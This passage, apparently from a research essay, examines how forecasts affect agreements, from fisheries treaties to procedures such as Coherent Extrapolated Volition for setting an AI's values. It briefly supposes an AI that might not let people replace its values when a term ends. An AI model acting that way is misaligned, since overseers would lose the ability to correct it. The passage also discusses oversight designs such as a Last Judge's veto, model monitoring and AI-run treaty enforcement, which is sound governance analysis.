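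A change in ocean conditions in the late 1970s favoured northern salmon. Over the following years, Alaskan stocks flourished, while many coho and chinook runs from Washington and Oregon declined. Alaskan boats caught more salmon from Canadian rivers, and Canadian boats found fewer American salmon to catch.

Suppose boats from each country used to catch a million of the other's salmon a year, and after the shift the Americans caught 1.4 million and the Canadians 0.6 million. To restore the balance, the United States would have to give up 800,000 fish a year or pay Canada their value. If the shift looked likely to last, the United States would have a good reason to delay a new agreement.

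Canada and the United States could not agree on a full set of new salmon catch limits after the old ones expired in the early 1990s. In 1994 Canada began charging American fishing boats C$1,500 to pass through its coastal waters. In 1997 Canadian fishers blockaded an Alaskan ferry in the port of Prince Rupert. The countries reached a new agreement in 1999 that tied many catch limits to the number of fish. The United States also agreed to put $140 million into two funds for research and for improving salmon stocks and habitat.

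The fish had actually moved, and by the 1990s both governments were reacting to catches they could already count as well as to expectations about future ones. The agreement therefore broke down not only because the parties could foresee who would gain. A perfect forecast in 1985 would have shown that the balance would shift against Canada, and it might have prevented the treaty or led Canada to insist on a different formula. Nobody made such a forecast, so we cannot tell from this case which would have happened.

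American politics also made agreement difficult. The American side needed the consent of three representatives, one for Alaska, one for Washington and Oregon, and one for the treaty tribes, so Alaska could block a deal that helped the others. The treaty's principle of equal benefits was vague, and the countries disputed how to value the fish each caught from the other's rivers. Falling stocks then gave both countries more reason to settle, especially after the US government listed several salmon populations as threatened or endangered.

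The 1999 agreement gave forecasts a useful role. For some chinook fisheries, scientists from both countries estimate the number of fish before each season, and a formula the governments have already accepted turns the estimate into a catch limit. A poor forecast for one year does not reopen the argument about shares. The American money resembles the side payments in the treaty models, although it goes into joint funds rather than directly to the country that loses fish.

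The treaty protecting northern fur seals ended without a clear winner when the United States refused to ratify a 1984 protocol that would have extended it. Young reports that the refusal is widely attributed to a sharp fall in the number of seals and to the view of many American animal rights advocates that the treaty did not protect the seals well enough. As with the salmon, the state of the animals changed, but here values also mattered.

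### What a few cases cannot show

These cases are a biased sample of negotiations. Scholars write about the seabed model because delegates used it and a settlement followed, and about the salmon dispute because it became so bitter. If a government decided not to begin negotiations because of a forecast, there may be no treaty, conference record or case study. A collection of famous negotiations will therefore miss many of the agreements that prediction prevented, as well as models that delegates ignored.

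Researchers also cannot observe how the same delegates would have negotiated at the Law of the Sea conference without MIT's figures. They could better judge a forecast's effect by studying one that changed while the underlying facts did not, such as a corrected estimate of a fish stock. They would then need to compare countries that the correction favoured with countries it hurt, and to know what each had been willing to accept beforehand, which governments usually keep secret.

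It is also unclear how far lessons from environmental treaties apply elsewhere. Young presumes that they do, because he sees no fundamental difference between environmental regimes and other kinds. But Koremenos found that economic agreements have expiry dates much more often than environmental ones, which gives some reason for doubt. Signing is also a limited measure of success, because a treaty that everyone signs when nobody can predict its effects may have very little effect. Levy, Young and Zürn describe how researchers moved from studying how regimes form to studying whether they work.

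None of these negotiations had a credible forecast before signing that showed for the first time who would lose, which is the event that matters most for the Hirshleifer effect. The seabed delegates already knew whether they would gain or lose, the Antarctic governments never found out, and the salmon negotiators learned after they had signed.

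## Forecasting what an AI value procedure will decide

Before groups agree on a procedure for deciding an AI's values, they might learn whose values will lose. The effect of such a forecast would depend on why they were willing to agree and what they would get without an agreement.

### A procedure meant to prevent a fight

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), introduces his proposal with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew the facts. CEV extends this idea to what all of humanity would want if people knew the facts, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed together. The AI would act where these wishes agreed.

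Agreement in this sense depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A weak and confused preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's extrapolated wishes favoured some other arrangement over CEV, the AI would replace CEV with it.

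One of Yudkowsky's aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the starting design. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who could build such an AI but fear that their own mistakes would ruin the future of Islam. They ask what advice they would give an atheist who was building one. The atheist would ignore an instruction to follow the Qur'an, so they would tell him not to trust his present beliefs, to work out what he would think if he were wiser, and to include everyone in the world. By the same reasoning, they should follow this advice themselves. They would accept it hoping that everyone, on reflection, would see the truth of Islam, while the atheist could accept it expecting the opposite.

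Yudkowsky thought that cautious rivals would probably not know whether they had anything to fight over, and "could agree not to care" until they found out. He also saw that learning the outcome could undo such an agreement. He would not want the programmers to discover that everyone would end up an atheist, because this might tempt them to interfere.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, compares the rivals to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and both would reject a compromise they knew to be wrong. But they could agree to let the AI work out the answer from the evidence. Arbital notes that this is easier before the AI has produced an answer, or if it does not reveal it. While the result is unknown, a woman who wants the AI to follow her wishes alone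 can give others little reason to agree, since she cannot show that her extrapolated wishes are closer to theirs than a rival's are. Giving everyone equal weight then looks like the obvious choice.

A reader disputes this in a comment on the Arbital article, arguing that people could just as easily propose weighting everyone by their present influence, or counting everyone who has ever lived. Equal weighting would also greatly reduce the influence of almost every AI researcher, investor and regulator. A company head who sees a one in ten chance of deciding an AI's values alone would be trading that chance for about one eight-billionth of the say. If the aim is to prevent conflict, the commenter argues, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that nobody gains by defecting. This problem arises even without a forecast of the verdict, because powerful people can already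 see how much influence they would lose. Arbital later added a safeguard under which the result could be rejected, but not rewritten, based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors.

### Two reasons to accept the same procedure

Suppose two groups disagree about what an AI system should value, and a procedure will choose between them. Each group values a win at 1 and a loss at 0. If they reject the procedure, they will fight over the AI, and each values the fight at 0.3. A group will therefore accept the procedure if it has at least a 30% chance of winning, so even a group that expects to lose may accept in order to avoid the fight. If both groups believe the same forecast, their chances add up to 100%, so both will accept as long as the first group's chance is between 30% and 70%.

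Now suppose that without the procedure the two groups would reach a compromise worth 0.6 to each. Each group would need more than a 60% chance of winning to prefer the procedure, and no shared forecast can give both of them that. Both will sign only if their beliefs conflict through mutual optimism, for example if each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. Any forecast that both groups believe will therefore end the agreement.

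| What the groups believe | Value of the procedure to each | If the alternative is conflict (0.3 each) | If the alternative is compromise (0.6 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both think the odds are even | 0.5 and 0.5 | Both accept | Both refuse |
| Both give the first group 65% | 0.65 and 0.35 | Both accept | Second group refuses |
| Both give the first group 80% | 0.8 and 0.2 | Second group refuses | Second group refuses |
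| Each gives itself 70% | 0.7 and 0.7, as each sees it | Both accept | Both accept |

When the alternative to an agreement is conflict, an accurate enough forecast does harm. Suppose two groups have even odds of winning under the agreement, and a forecast then shows which one is likely to win. If the forecast is right 65% of the time, both groups still sign and lose nothing on average. If it is right 75% of the time, the likely loser refuses to sign and they fight, so each gets 0.3 instead of an average of 0.5.

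Losing agreement on a procedure can leave the groups better off overall if they compromise instead. If a forecast gives even odds, the procedure is worth only 0.5 to each group, so they compromise and each gets 0.6. If the forecast gives the first group an 80% chance, that group would rather keep the procedure, but the second will refuse, and they compromise again. The first group then gets 0.6 instead of 0.8, and the second gets 0.6 instead of 0.2. Their combined total is 1.2 instead of 1, although the first group has reason to complain. Whether a forecast does harm by destroying support for a procedure therefore depends on what the groups do instead.

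Political scientists have used mutual optimism to explain why countries fight wars when both would do better to negotiate. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) argues that mutual optimism cannot explain war between rational opponents if both must choose to fight and either can settle instead. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree, they bet on whose number is higher, at a small cost to each. Alice might be willing to bet on a 4, which beats three of the six numbers and loses to two. But Bob will reason the same way and refuse to bet on anything below 4, so if he agrees, the best she can hope for is a tie. She should therefore bet only on a 5 or 6. Bob will do the same, which makes a 5 a bad bet too. A 6 can then only tie with another 6, so they never bet.

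By the same logic, a group that could get a compromise worth 0.6 should become suspicious when its rival is just as eager to sign. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War*, a reply to *Mutual Optimism and War*, accepts the mathematics but argues that two of the assumptions are implausible in a crisis between states. Relaxing either one lets optimism cause war again. War may start when only one side wants it, so a value procedure that requires everyone's consent fits Fey and Ramsay's assumptions better than war does. Mutual optimism should therefore seldom sustain such a procedure among people who ask themselves why their opponents agree.

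### Optimism about other people's opinions

Many people do not seem to reason so carefully. In *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, Rogers et al. (2017) asked 254 Americans about nine topics, from abortion to mobile phones. On every topic, people tended to expect that more of the population would come to share their view. For example, 91% of those who wanted easier access to abortion predicted that more Americans would favour it in 20 years, compared with 47% of those who wanted access to be harder. In a second study, with 602 people, supporters of Donald Trump thought that 49% of the participants supported him and that this would rise to 57% a year later. His opponents thought that 37% supported him and that this would fall to 29%. The difference persisted when people could earn money by predicting accurately.

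Rogers et al. found that this optimism was strongest for views that people considered objective rather than matters of taste. Someone who thinks her moral views are objectively true might therefore expect a procedure such as CEV to support them. The evidence is indirect, because participants predicted what future people would believe, which may differ from what wiser people would want.

A field experiment in Mexico City shows that forecasts can lead opponents to compromise. In *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018) studied dismissed workers who were suing their former employers in the city's labour court. The two sides' estimates of their chances of winning added up to far more than 100%. The researchers gave some litigants predictions for their own cases from machine-learning models trained on 5,000 finished cases. In the first phase, this raised same-day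 settlements by 75%. In the 2024 published version, Sadka and colleagues report that predictions nearly doubled settlement rates.

The additional settlements left the typical worker better off. Lawsuits often last for years, and more than half of workers who win a judgment never collect anything. The predictions increased settlements only when the worker was present, which suggests that lawyers did not pass them on. Sadka and colleagues point out that lawyers' interests often differ from their clients'. The interests of people who negotiate about AI on behalf of a country or a movement could also differ from those of the people they represent, so a forecast that reaches only the negotiators may have little effect.

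### How far the comparison with insurance holds

The two households' forecast changed what each could get without an agreement. A forecast of a value procedure's verdict instead changes what the groups can get from the agreement, but not what they can get without it. In the conflict example, the groups still have 1 to divide if they sign and 0.6 between them if they fight, so the surplus is 0.4 whatever the forecast.

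The forecast breaks that agreement only because the winner takes everything. Suppose the first group has an 80% chance of winning and promises the second group 15% of the value if it wins. The procedure is then worth 0.68 to the first group and 0.32 to the second, so both will sign. Even if the first group were certain to win, it could offer 35% and both would still do better than by fighting. The second group can ask for a share because it can still fight. If the forecast also showed that the second group would lose the fight, that group would have nothing to bargain with, like the household whose house was going to burn.

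Whether the groups can adjust the terms in this way depends on what they are competing for. They can divide land, energy or distant galaxies much more easily than a universal rule. Arbital considers the possibility that most people, even on reflection, would allow others to create artificial people in order to hurt them, and that a minority would find this abhorrent. The minority might think permitting it on half of all planets was hardly better than permitting it everywhere.

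Groups that cannot divide a single question may still be able to trade one question for another. Suppose one group puts a weight of 0.8 on the first of two questions and 0.2 on the second, while another group's weights are the reverse. If a coin toss settles each question, both groups expect 0.5. If each group gets its way on the question it cares about more, both get 0.8, which also beats the compromise worth 0.6. CEV could produce some of these trades by itself, because it gives strong preferences more weight. In Arbital's example, a minority who care a lot about animals could protect them from a majority who would gain little by hurting them. A forecast of how much each group cares about each question would make such trades easier to find.

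Insurance also depends on risk aversion. Suppose the two groups can either split the future equally or take an even chance of winning everything. If winning everything is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.5. A group whose satisfaction grows with the square root of its share values half at 0.71, so it prefers the split. A group whose satisfaction is proportional to its share values half at 0.5 and is indifferent. A group that sees little point in half a victory might value it at 0.25 and would rather gamble.

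People who mainly want good lives for themselves and their families probably resemble the first group, since a small share of a very rich future would be enough for them. The commenter on Arbital makes a similar point but adds that many people also have preferences about the rest of the world, which compete for resources. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible may consider twice the resources twice as good. She then has no reason to insure, although she may still want to avoid a fight that wastes resources.

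Fear of a terrible outcome can make people accept very poor terms. A 2023 Arbital note credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing this danger in a bargaining model of Bostrom's, in which one person chosen at random decides everything if the talks fail. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and the other 99% value the best future at 1 and hell at −100. Failed talks are then worth at most 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to the 99%, so they would give the 1% control of all resources in return for a promise to do no harm. A forecast that revealed this before anyone signed would prevent an agreement that should not be made.

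Some people may support a procedure because they think it is fair, as many of Weidinger and colleagues' participants seem to have done. A forecast gives these people less reason to leave. Arbital appeals to fairness when it presents CEV as a way for an AI's builders to avoid imposing their own wishes on everyone else.

Others may want the right answer. A scientist who learns that his figure for the electron's mass is wrong has a reason to change his mind, and Fred would be glad to hear that the diamond is in box B. To someone who thinks of CEV this way, a forecast that it will reject her view is evidence that she is mistaken. But she would have to trust both the forecast and the extrapolation, and the conclusion might be hard to accept. Yudkowsky calls some volitions "medium distance", meaning that a person would agree with them only after long education and argument, and a forecast would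 give her the conclusion without either. He notes that most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and he expects even a very good future to include something that would horrify people today.

A forecast that people's values will converge could strengthen support for a procedure. If both groups would come to want the same future, and each already values that future at 0.9, they will prefer the procedure to a compromise worth 0.6. Convergence is less attractive to people who expect to hate the result. For example, a forecast that everyone would come to agree on atheism would not reassure the al-Qaeda programmers.

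No one can observe extrapolated wishes, but deliberative polls give a rough idea of how reflection changes opinions. The organisers survey a representative group of citizens, give them information and time to discuss an issue, then survey them again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), average opinions often change substantially, and people sometimes become less polarised on complex policy questions. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses three large polls and finds that participants changed places relative to one another instead of all moving together. Whether their views became more alike depended on the context. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that people's different moralities rest on a shared human core. That view gives little reason to expect CEV to find much agreement.

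Even if deliberation doesn't make people's views converge, the chance of switching sides could help them agree on a procedure, because someone who can't tell which side she will end up on is behind a veil of uncertainty. A simulation that predicted how she would change her mind would remove that uncertainty.

### Predicting individual answers

Researchers now try to make such predictions by giving a language model information about a real person and asking it to answer as that person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects that used unusually detailed information. One created digital twins of 1,052 people from long interviews. The twins' accuracy on survey questions was 86% of the rate at which the participants repeated their own answers. The other project used more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 people and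 predicted 71.7% of further answers correctly. Those participants repeated about 82% of their own answers, so the twins scored roughly 88% by the same measure.

Predictions can be accurate on average but reveal little about individuals. Wang and colleagues found that twins could reproduce the average result of an experiment while showing little about who would differ from it. More capable models and richer information did not reliably solve this. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a finding that post-training, which turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, makes models less like people.

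Votes in American elections are fairly easy to predict because they closely follow ideology. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had two models predict how survey respondents voted in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections, using profiles that included age, race, education and ideology. The models correctly predicted about 85% of individual votes, but their predicted vote share for a demographic group could be wrong by 10 percentage points or more.

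A model that predicts 85% of individual votes correctly can still predict the wrong winner. Suppose 52 of 100 voters choose one candidate and 48 the other. If the model misclassifies ten of the first candidate's voters and five of the second's, it gets 85 votes right but predicts that the first candidate will lose 47 to 53. Querying the model again does not help if it keeps making the same mistakes. Qi and colleagues found that repeated queries did not reduce the errors for groups, and that an instruction to be fair could double them.

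Other researchers have had more success. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) trained models to predict which policy proposals Brazilians would choose from the programmes of presidential candidates Lula and Bolsonaro. The models did better than a rule based on people's political orientation in 21 of 24 cases. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reconstructed the 2021 Czech parliamentary election from voter profiles, with errors similar to those of late opinion polls. But developers trained these models after the election, so the models may have learned some of the results.

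### Predicting what a group will decide

A deliberating panel is harder to predict, because its members may change their minds. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated foreign-policy experiments that other researchers had run with 771 real groups, whose members either decided as equals or advised a leader. In one experiment, groups took more risks when the researchers described the options in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved, and the simulated groups did the same. The real and simulated effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons. The simulations did not show which people would respond most, and the simulated members disagreed too little on two of the three tasks. The simulations were therefore better at predicting which way a change would shift a group's decision than what the group would decide.

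Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried to reproduce an entire deliberative poll from 2017, in which a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors at Shin-Kori. They used six language models, each of which played 498 people based on real survey records. The simulated citizens read summaries of the arguments and then debated in groups of six.

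| Stage | Real panel in favour of resuming | Simulated panels in favour, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57% | 29% to 89% |
| After information | 59% | 34% to 63% |
| After discussion | 59% | 31% to 49% |

All six simulations ended with a majority against the real panel's recommendation, although all six models stated that recommendation correctly when asked directly. Deliberation also made little difference in the simulations. When the simulated citizens could not see what the others had written, their final support for resuming changed by at most 9 points. A better simulation may already be possible, because the researchers mostly used cheaper models and switched off their extended reasoning, and the simulated debates were much less extensive than the panel's three-day session.

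In the two-group example, a forecast that starts from even odds has to be right more than 70% of the time to break an agreement made to avoid conflict. The Korean results give no reason to think that simulations can predict a deliberating panel that well. An ordinary vote on a familiar question may be much easier to predict, and a good opinion poll could be enough.

But a forecast can end an agreement even if it is wrong, as long as people believe it. Rivals may also believe different forecasts. Before the Shin-Kori debate, support for resuming construction was 29% in one simulation and 89% in another. If each side had relied on the simulation that favoured it, both could have become more confident of winning. Unreliable forecasts could therefore sustain mutual optimism that a single forecast trusted by both sides would end.

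Nobody can test a forecast of CEV against real answers, because nobody has reflected under the conditions CEV describes. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, objects that CEV requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation. Anyone who could reliably forecast the result could almost carry out the procedure. People might therefore remain uncertain about CEV's verdict much longer than about the result of a vote, though they could still learn part of the verdict early, such as what most people would conclude about the treatment of animals.

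If the judge is an existing AI model, the parties may be able to run the procedure instead of forecasting its result. In August 2025, OpenAI compared the public's judgements with those of GPT-5 Thinking, which ranked answers according to the company's written rules for its models. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Two groups considering such a model to settle a dispute could each privately ask it the question before signing, and reject the model if they disliked the answer. Choosing a model that does not yet exist, as in Forethought's example, would prevent this.

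Predictable votes are also easier to manipulate. Suppose 40 voters favour option A, 35 favour B and 25 favour C, and C's supporters prefer B to A. If everyone votes honestly, A wins. If C's supporters can foresee this, they can vote for B, and B will win 60 to 40. With a panel, a group might instead press for the wording that helps its side in simulations. Because Zhu and colleagues' simulations usually got the direction of such effects right, this manipulation may become practical before anyone can reliably predict a panel's verdict.

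## The order of signing, forecasting and review in alignment governance

Rivals may find it easier to agree on a procedure if none of them sees its verdict first. But if nobody looks at the verdict, a very powerful AI might carry out an unnoticed mistake everywhere. The parties therefore have to decide when to sign, when to look at the verdict, and what anyone may do after seeing it.

Arbital illustrates the problem by imagining that the ancient Greeks had built an AI that could work out their coherent extrapolated volition. If they looked at the result before the AI acted on it, they might see a future without glorious deaths in battle and reject it. If they refused on principle to look, a flaw in the AI's design might lead it to turn the world into paperclips. Looking lets people catch errors, but it also tempts them to override a sound verdict because they dislike it, a temptation Arbital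 calls moral hazard.

### A judge who can only say yes or no

Yudkowsky suggested that the programmers might appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the predicted outcome and either let the AI proceed or stop it, with no other input. He left open whether a judge would be necessary. He would always let the programmers decline to go ahead, but would not let them adjust the outcome to suit themselves. His general rule was to trust nothing until it works better than you do, so the programmers should first confirm that the AI is better than they are at checking AI designs.

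In Arbital's version, one person looks at the predicted future, and if she says no, the programmers learn nothing else. She might sit in a room with explosives that go off if she enters a 0. This extreme secrecy is meant to prevent programmers from learning what she objected to, since they could then keep changing the design until it produced a future they liked. Arbital also warns that examining the AI's calculations could itself be dangerous, because a simulated future might contain something that could take over the viewer's mind.

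Programmers gain more influence over the future if they can try again after a refusal. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence (the base-2 logarithm of 3). Sixteen attempts would amount to 4 bits, and he would consider the programmers incompetent if they needed that many. Arbital adds that if a project needed a dozen attempts, the attempt that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

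Suppose each design has a 20% chance of being sound, and the judge approves every sound design but also one flawed design in ten. With one attempt, the chance that the AI will run a flawed design is 8%. With up to three attempts it is 18%, and with up to twelve it is 28%. The chance of running a sound design also rises, from 20% with one attempt to 70% with up to twelve, so the programmers will be tempted to keep trying. They could reduce the danger by improving their designs between attempts, but they would learn very little from a bare 0.

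The judge also has to distinguish an error from a sound verdict that shocks her. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that strictly follows each individual's wishes, including those of infants, who do not yet wish to become human adults. The judge might see grieving parents whose children had grown into something else, along with sophisticated moral arguments for allowing it. Yudkowsky did not expect this outcome, but he thought he would get at least one of ten such questions wrong.

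### A vote by the people who built the system

Arbital's staged vote deals with a different worry, that the procedure will work as designed and most of humanity will turn out to want something terrible. It has four steps:

1. The AI works out what everyone alive would want on reflection, leaving out any concern they would have about the vote that follows.
2. It works out what the project's contributors would want, giving more weight to those who contributed more, and lets these extrapolated contributors accept or reject the first result. They cannot amend it, and they judge only whether it is too horrible to allow, ignoring whether the next step might suit them better.
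3. If they reject it, the AI starts again with everyone alive but leaves out whatever parts of people's extrapolated decision-making would ignore everyone else's wishes if they had the power.
4. The extrapolated contributors vote on this second result. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely and the real people decide what to do next.

No living person sees the verdict, so nobody can meddle with it. But the vote relies on the same extrapolation as the verdict, so if the AI misunderstands what people would want, it may also misunderstand what the contributors would reject. A human judge is better able to catch such an error, while the staged vote guards against an accurate verdict that the builders would find monstrous.

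The process can end in three ways, so it gives the contributors at most 1.6 bits of influence, the same as Yudkowsky's three attempts. Outsiders get no vote at the second or fourth step. Arbital's justification is that fairness does not oblige people to run something they would regret having built. A rival country that contributed nothing might reply that it is asked to accept a verdict only the other side can reject. In 2004 Yudkowsky was warier of such additions, and wrote that anyone who wanted to tamper with CEV just to make it come out "right" might as well abandon it.

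### Four possible orders

The two groups from the previous section each value a win at 1, a loss at 0 and a fight over the AI at 0.3. The procedure is equally likely to favour either group. In this example, there is also a 10% chance that the system contains a fatal error, which is worth 0 to both groups. A perfect forecast can show which group the procedure favours, but only someone who examines the finished system's output can find the error. If anyone stops the system, the groups fight.

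| Order | Value to each group if neither looks early | Value to a group that secretly looks first | Value to the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, then forecast | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Forecast, then sign on fixed terms | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Forecast, then sign on negotiated terms | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Sign for half the future, then renegotiate | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Sign early, with a right to stop errors | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

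If the groups sign before they forecast, both expect to gain, but the loser has to keep its word after learning that it has lost. If it can leave and fight, the value to each group falls to 0.30, which is no better than not signing.

A group that secretly forecasts the verdict will sign only if it is going to win. Its rival will then lose whenever the two sign and fight whenever they do not, so the rival would have done better to refuse from the start. A group that suspects this should sign only if it thinks there is less than an even chance that the other has already made a forecast. The surest protection is to sign before anyone can forecast the verdict. Arbital presents CEV as something people can agree on now and others can carry out later, and suggests setting up commitments and checks in the meantime. It recommends CEV for a project's second advanced AI, after a first one with a limited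 task, so there could be a long gap between signing and running the procedure. The first AI might also be very good at forecasting the verdict, so the groups should sign before either has such an AI.

If the groups forecast before signing and the terms are fixed, the group forecast to lose refuses to sign and the groups fight. That group then gets 0.3 instead of the nothing it would have got by signing first. If the groups can divide what they are competing for, the winner can offer the loser a share in return for signing, and both do as well on average as if they had signed first. The winner has to hand over the share once the AI is running, so the groups need a way to enforce that promise. A group that learns the verdict early gains no bargaining advantage if the other group insists on waiting for the public forecast, but it could use the time to prepare for a fight. Forecasting first is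 therefore safest for groups that suspect each other of looking early and are competing for something divisible.

**The parties can sign for a limited term and renegotiate.** Forethought suggests that the first deal between two great powers might cover only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, and commit them to negotiate the rest towards the end of that period. The parties have to keep their word for a shorter time, and a tricked party loses less. In the example, the value to the group that did not look falls to 0.22 instead of 0.15.

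Forethought also objects that the next deal will favor whoever is stronger when the term ends, which removes much of the gain from signing in ignorance. It adds that if both sides know the deal will soon expire, they may race for the best bargaining position, and the first deal may collapse as well. The table assumes that the groups fight over the second half of the future. A limited term does not help with an error that kills everyone in the first half, and even if the groups could recover from the error, the value to each would be only about 0.38. People can limit the term of an AI value procedure only if the AI will let them replace its values when the term ends.

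The groups can sign early and give a judge the right to stop only fatal errors. An honest judge with this right raises the value to each group from 0.45 to 0.48, and could add the same amount to a deal that the groups negotiate after a forecast. The groups must be able to make the loser accept a verdict that the judge has approved, and make the judge ignore who won.

If the judge secretly favours the first group and stops the system whenever that group would lose, the first group can expect 0.62 and the second 0.17. The figures are the same if the first group secretly forecasts the verdict before signing, because in both cases the agreement goes ahead only if the verdict favours that group. The second group should still sign if it thinks the chance of such a bias is below 57%. A group that privately learns after signing that it will lose has a strong incentive to bribe or frighten the judge,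 so the groups need to protect her from outside pressure as well as keep her objections secret.

Even an honest judge can do harm by stopping a sound system. In the example, the groups are better off with a judge only if she stops fewer than one sound system in six. This limit depends on how bad the error would be. If both groups valued it at −1 instead of 0, they would be better off with a judge who stopped up to 72% of sound systems. Yudkowsky argued that people can always say no before the final decision and be no worse off than before. That may be true of a project with no rivals, but these two groups go back to a fight if they say no.

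### Making an early signature hold

Forethought considers several ways for great powers to enforce a deal that one of them will later want to break. The simplest is balanced growth, in which both sides expand in proportion and each retaliates if the other grows too fast or tries to grab more than its share. If a country values each year at 90% of the year before, losing one unit a year to retaliation from next year onwards is as bad for it as losing nine units today. It therefore won't break the deal for a one-off gain of less than nine units.

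Balanced growth works only if each side can see what the other has, both care enough about the future, and no single violation can be decisive. The last condition might require both sides to stay vulnerable to each other. Forethought cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear weapons so that neither superpower could attack without fear of retaliation. It worries that such a balance would be too fragile, because a country might secretly build the technology to break away from it.

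AI could also help countries bind themselves to agreements. A government could authorise an AI system to retaliate against cheating, even if retaliation no longer served any purpose by then. Forethought compares this to the "Dead Hand" mechanism for nuclear retaliation, but imagines a system that could match its response to the size of the violation. Each country could also install AI systems that would damage that country if it broke the deal. The other side would still have to verify that these systems would work, which may be as hard as finding a secret weapons programme.

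The third possibility is a joint enforcer, such as an impartial military force controlled by AI systems that both countries designed. In the past, any world police strong enough to enforce a treaty would have been a prime target for capture. Forethought thinks that AI systems might be much harder to corrupt and their motives easier to check. But rivals who cannot agree on an AI's values would first have to agree on the enforcer's values. They might manage this if the enforcer only had to uphold the treaty, since that would require much less agreement than deciding what the future should contain.

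The two countries might also merge some of their functions, as members of the European Union merged their trade policies and, in many cases, their currencies. Forethought cites a proposal by Goldstein and Salib that rival powers develop frontier AI together. Joint development would also help an AI value procedure, because neither side would have a more advanced model of its own to forecast the verdict with.

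Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination of these measures could work, but warns that leaders may find them too strange or untested to rely on. Nobody has tried the AI versions, so a country that needs to sign early would have to trust them before seeing them enforce anything.

### Signing before people know what they want

The strongest reason to delay signing is that early signers may not understand their own values. Forethought compares them to children, who in most societies can't marry, take on debt or sign long-term employment contracts. Someone might sell her claim on future resources because she can't imagine wanting more than she has, and later realise how much good she could have done with those resources. A government might sign on the advice of AI systems that its leaders neither trust nor understand. Such mistakes may be permanent if people can no longer earn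 back their wealth by working.

Forethought suggests several safeguards for people who reason poorly, as opposed to those who reason well and lose. One is an entry test that would let people make a deal only if they understood the stakes. Societies already disagree about what people must understand before they can consent to euthanasia or donate an organ, and they would probably disagree about this test too. Another safeguard is a right to void a deal if at least one side seriously misjudged the terms given what it could have known. Courts can already release people from contracts on grounds such as duress or mistake, but not for poor judgement alone. Forethought would consider wider grounds, and suggests that the parties could let a future AI model they agree on decide whether they had been foolish to sign.

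A right to void a deal creates its own moral hazard, because every loser has a reason to claim it misjudged the terms. If the losing group in the example could get a sound verdict voided one time in three, the value of signing early with an honest judge would fall from 0.48 to 0.42. The groups would still prefer this to a fight, but they would do slightly better with no judge and no right to void.

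Caps are easier to apply. Forethought suggests that nobody should be able to stake more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. It has individuals in mind, but a similar cap would preserve much of the benefit in its model of the United States and China. At even odds, each country values a race at 100 units and an even split at 5,000. If the winner had to hand over only 10%, it would keep 9,000 units and the loser would get about 1,000. Before the race, each country would value that deal at about 3,000. The winner would also gain only 1,000 units by breaking the agreement, instead of 5,000. Finally, Forethought suggests restricting what people can do with the resources they win, for example by forbidding them to build weapons.

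None of these safeguards would stop every bad deal, and Forethought concedes that they would block some good ones. It would permit the most promising and robust kinds of deal first and add others gradually. It is confident that allowing some early deals, with the right safeguards, would be much better than allowing none.

People who do not yet understand their values also risk less by agreeing on a procedure than by agreeing on an outcome, as long as the procedure lets them learn. Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into CEV, although he guessed that people's extrapolated wishes would soon add one. He wrote that if he chose ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He also preferred starting points that people could later change. A procedure that extrapolates everyone's wishes together could later lead to each individual getting their own wish, but one that began with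 separate wishes could never be replaced by a collective one.

This does not fully answer the case for delay, because signers can misjudge a procedure too. A libertarian who corresponded with Yudkowsky was uncomfortable that CEV could let a majority coerce a minority. Yudkowsky admitted that it could, and that he was wrong to allow this if libertarianism was correct. He could offer only the Last Judge, or whatever other check turned out to be necessary. Someone unsure whether she would be in that minority may reasonably want more time to think before signing, even though the delay could also let somebody forecast the answer.

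### What AI companies have signed so far

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the accord calls for. Each company should monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, and hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess it. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure someone fixes any problems.

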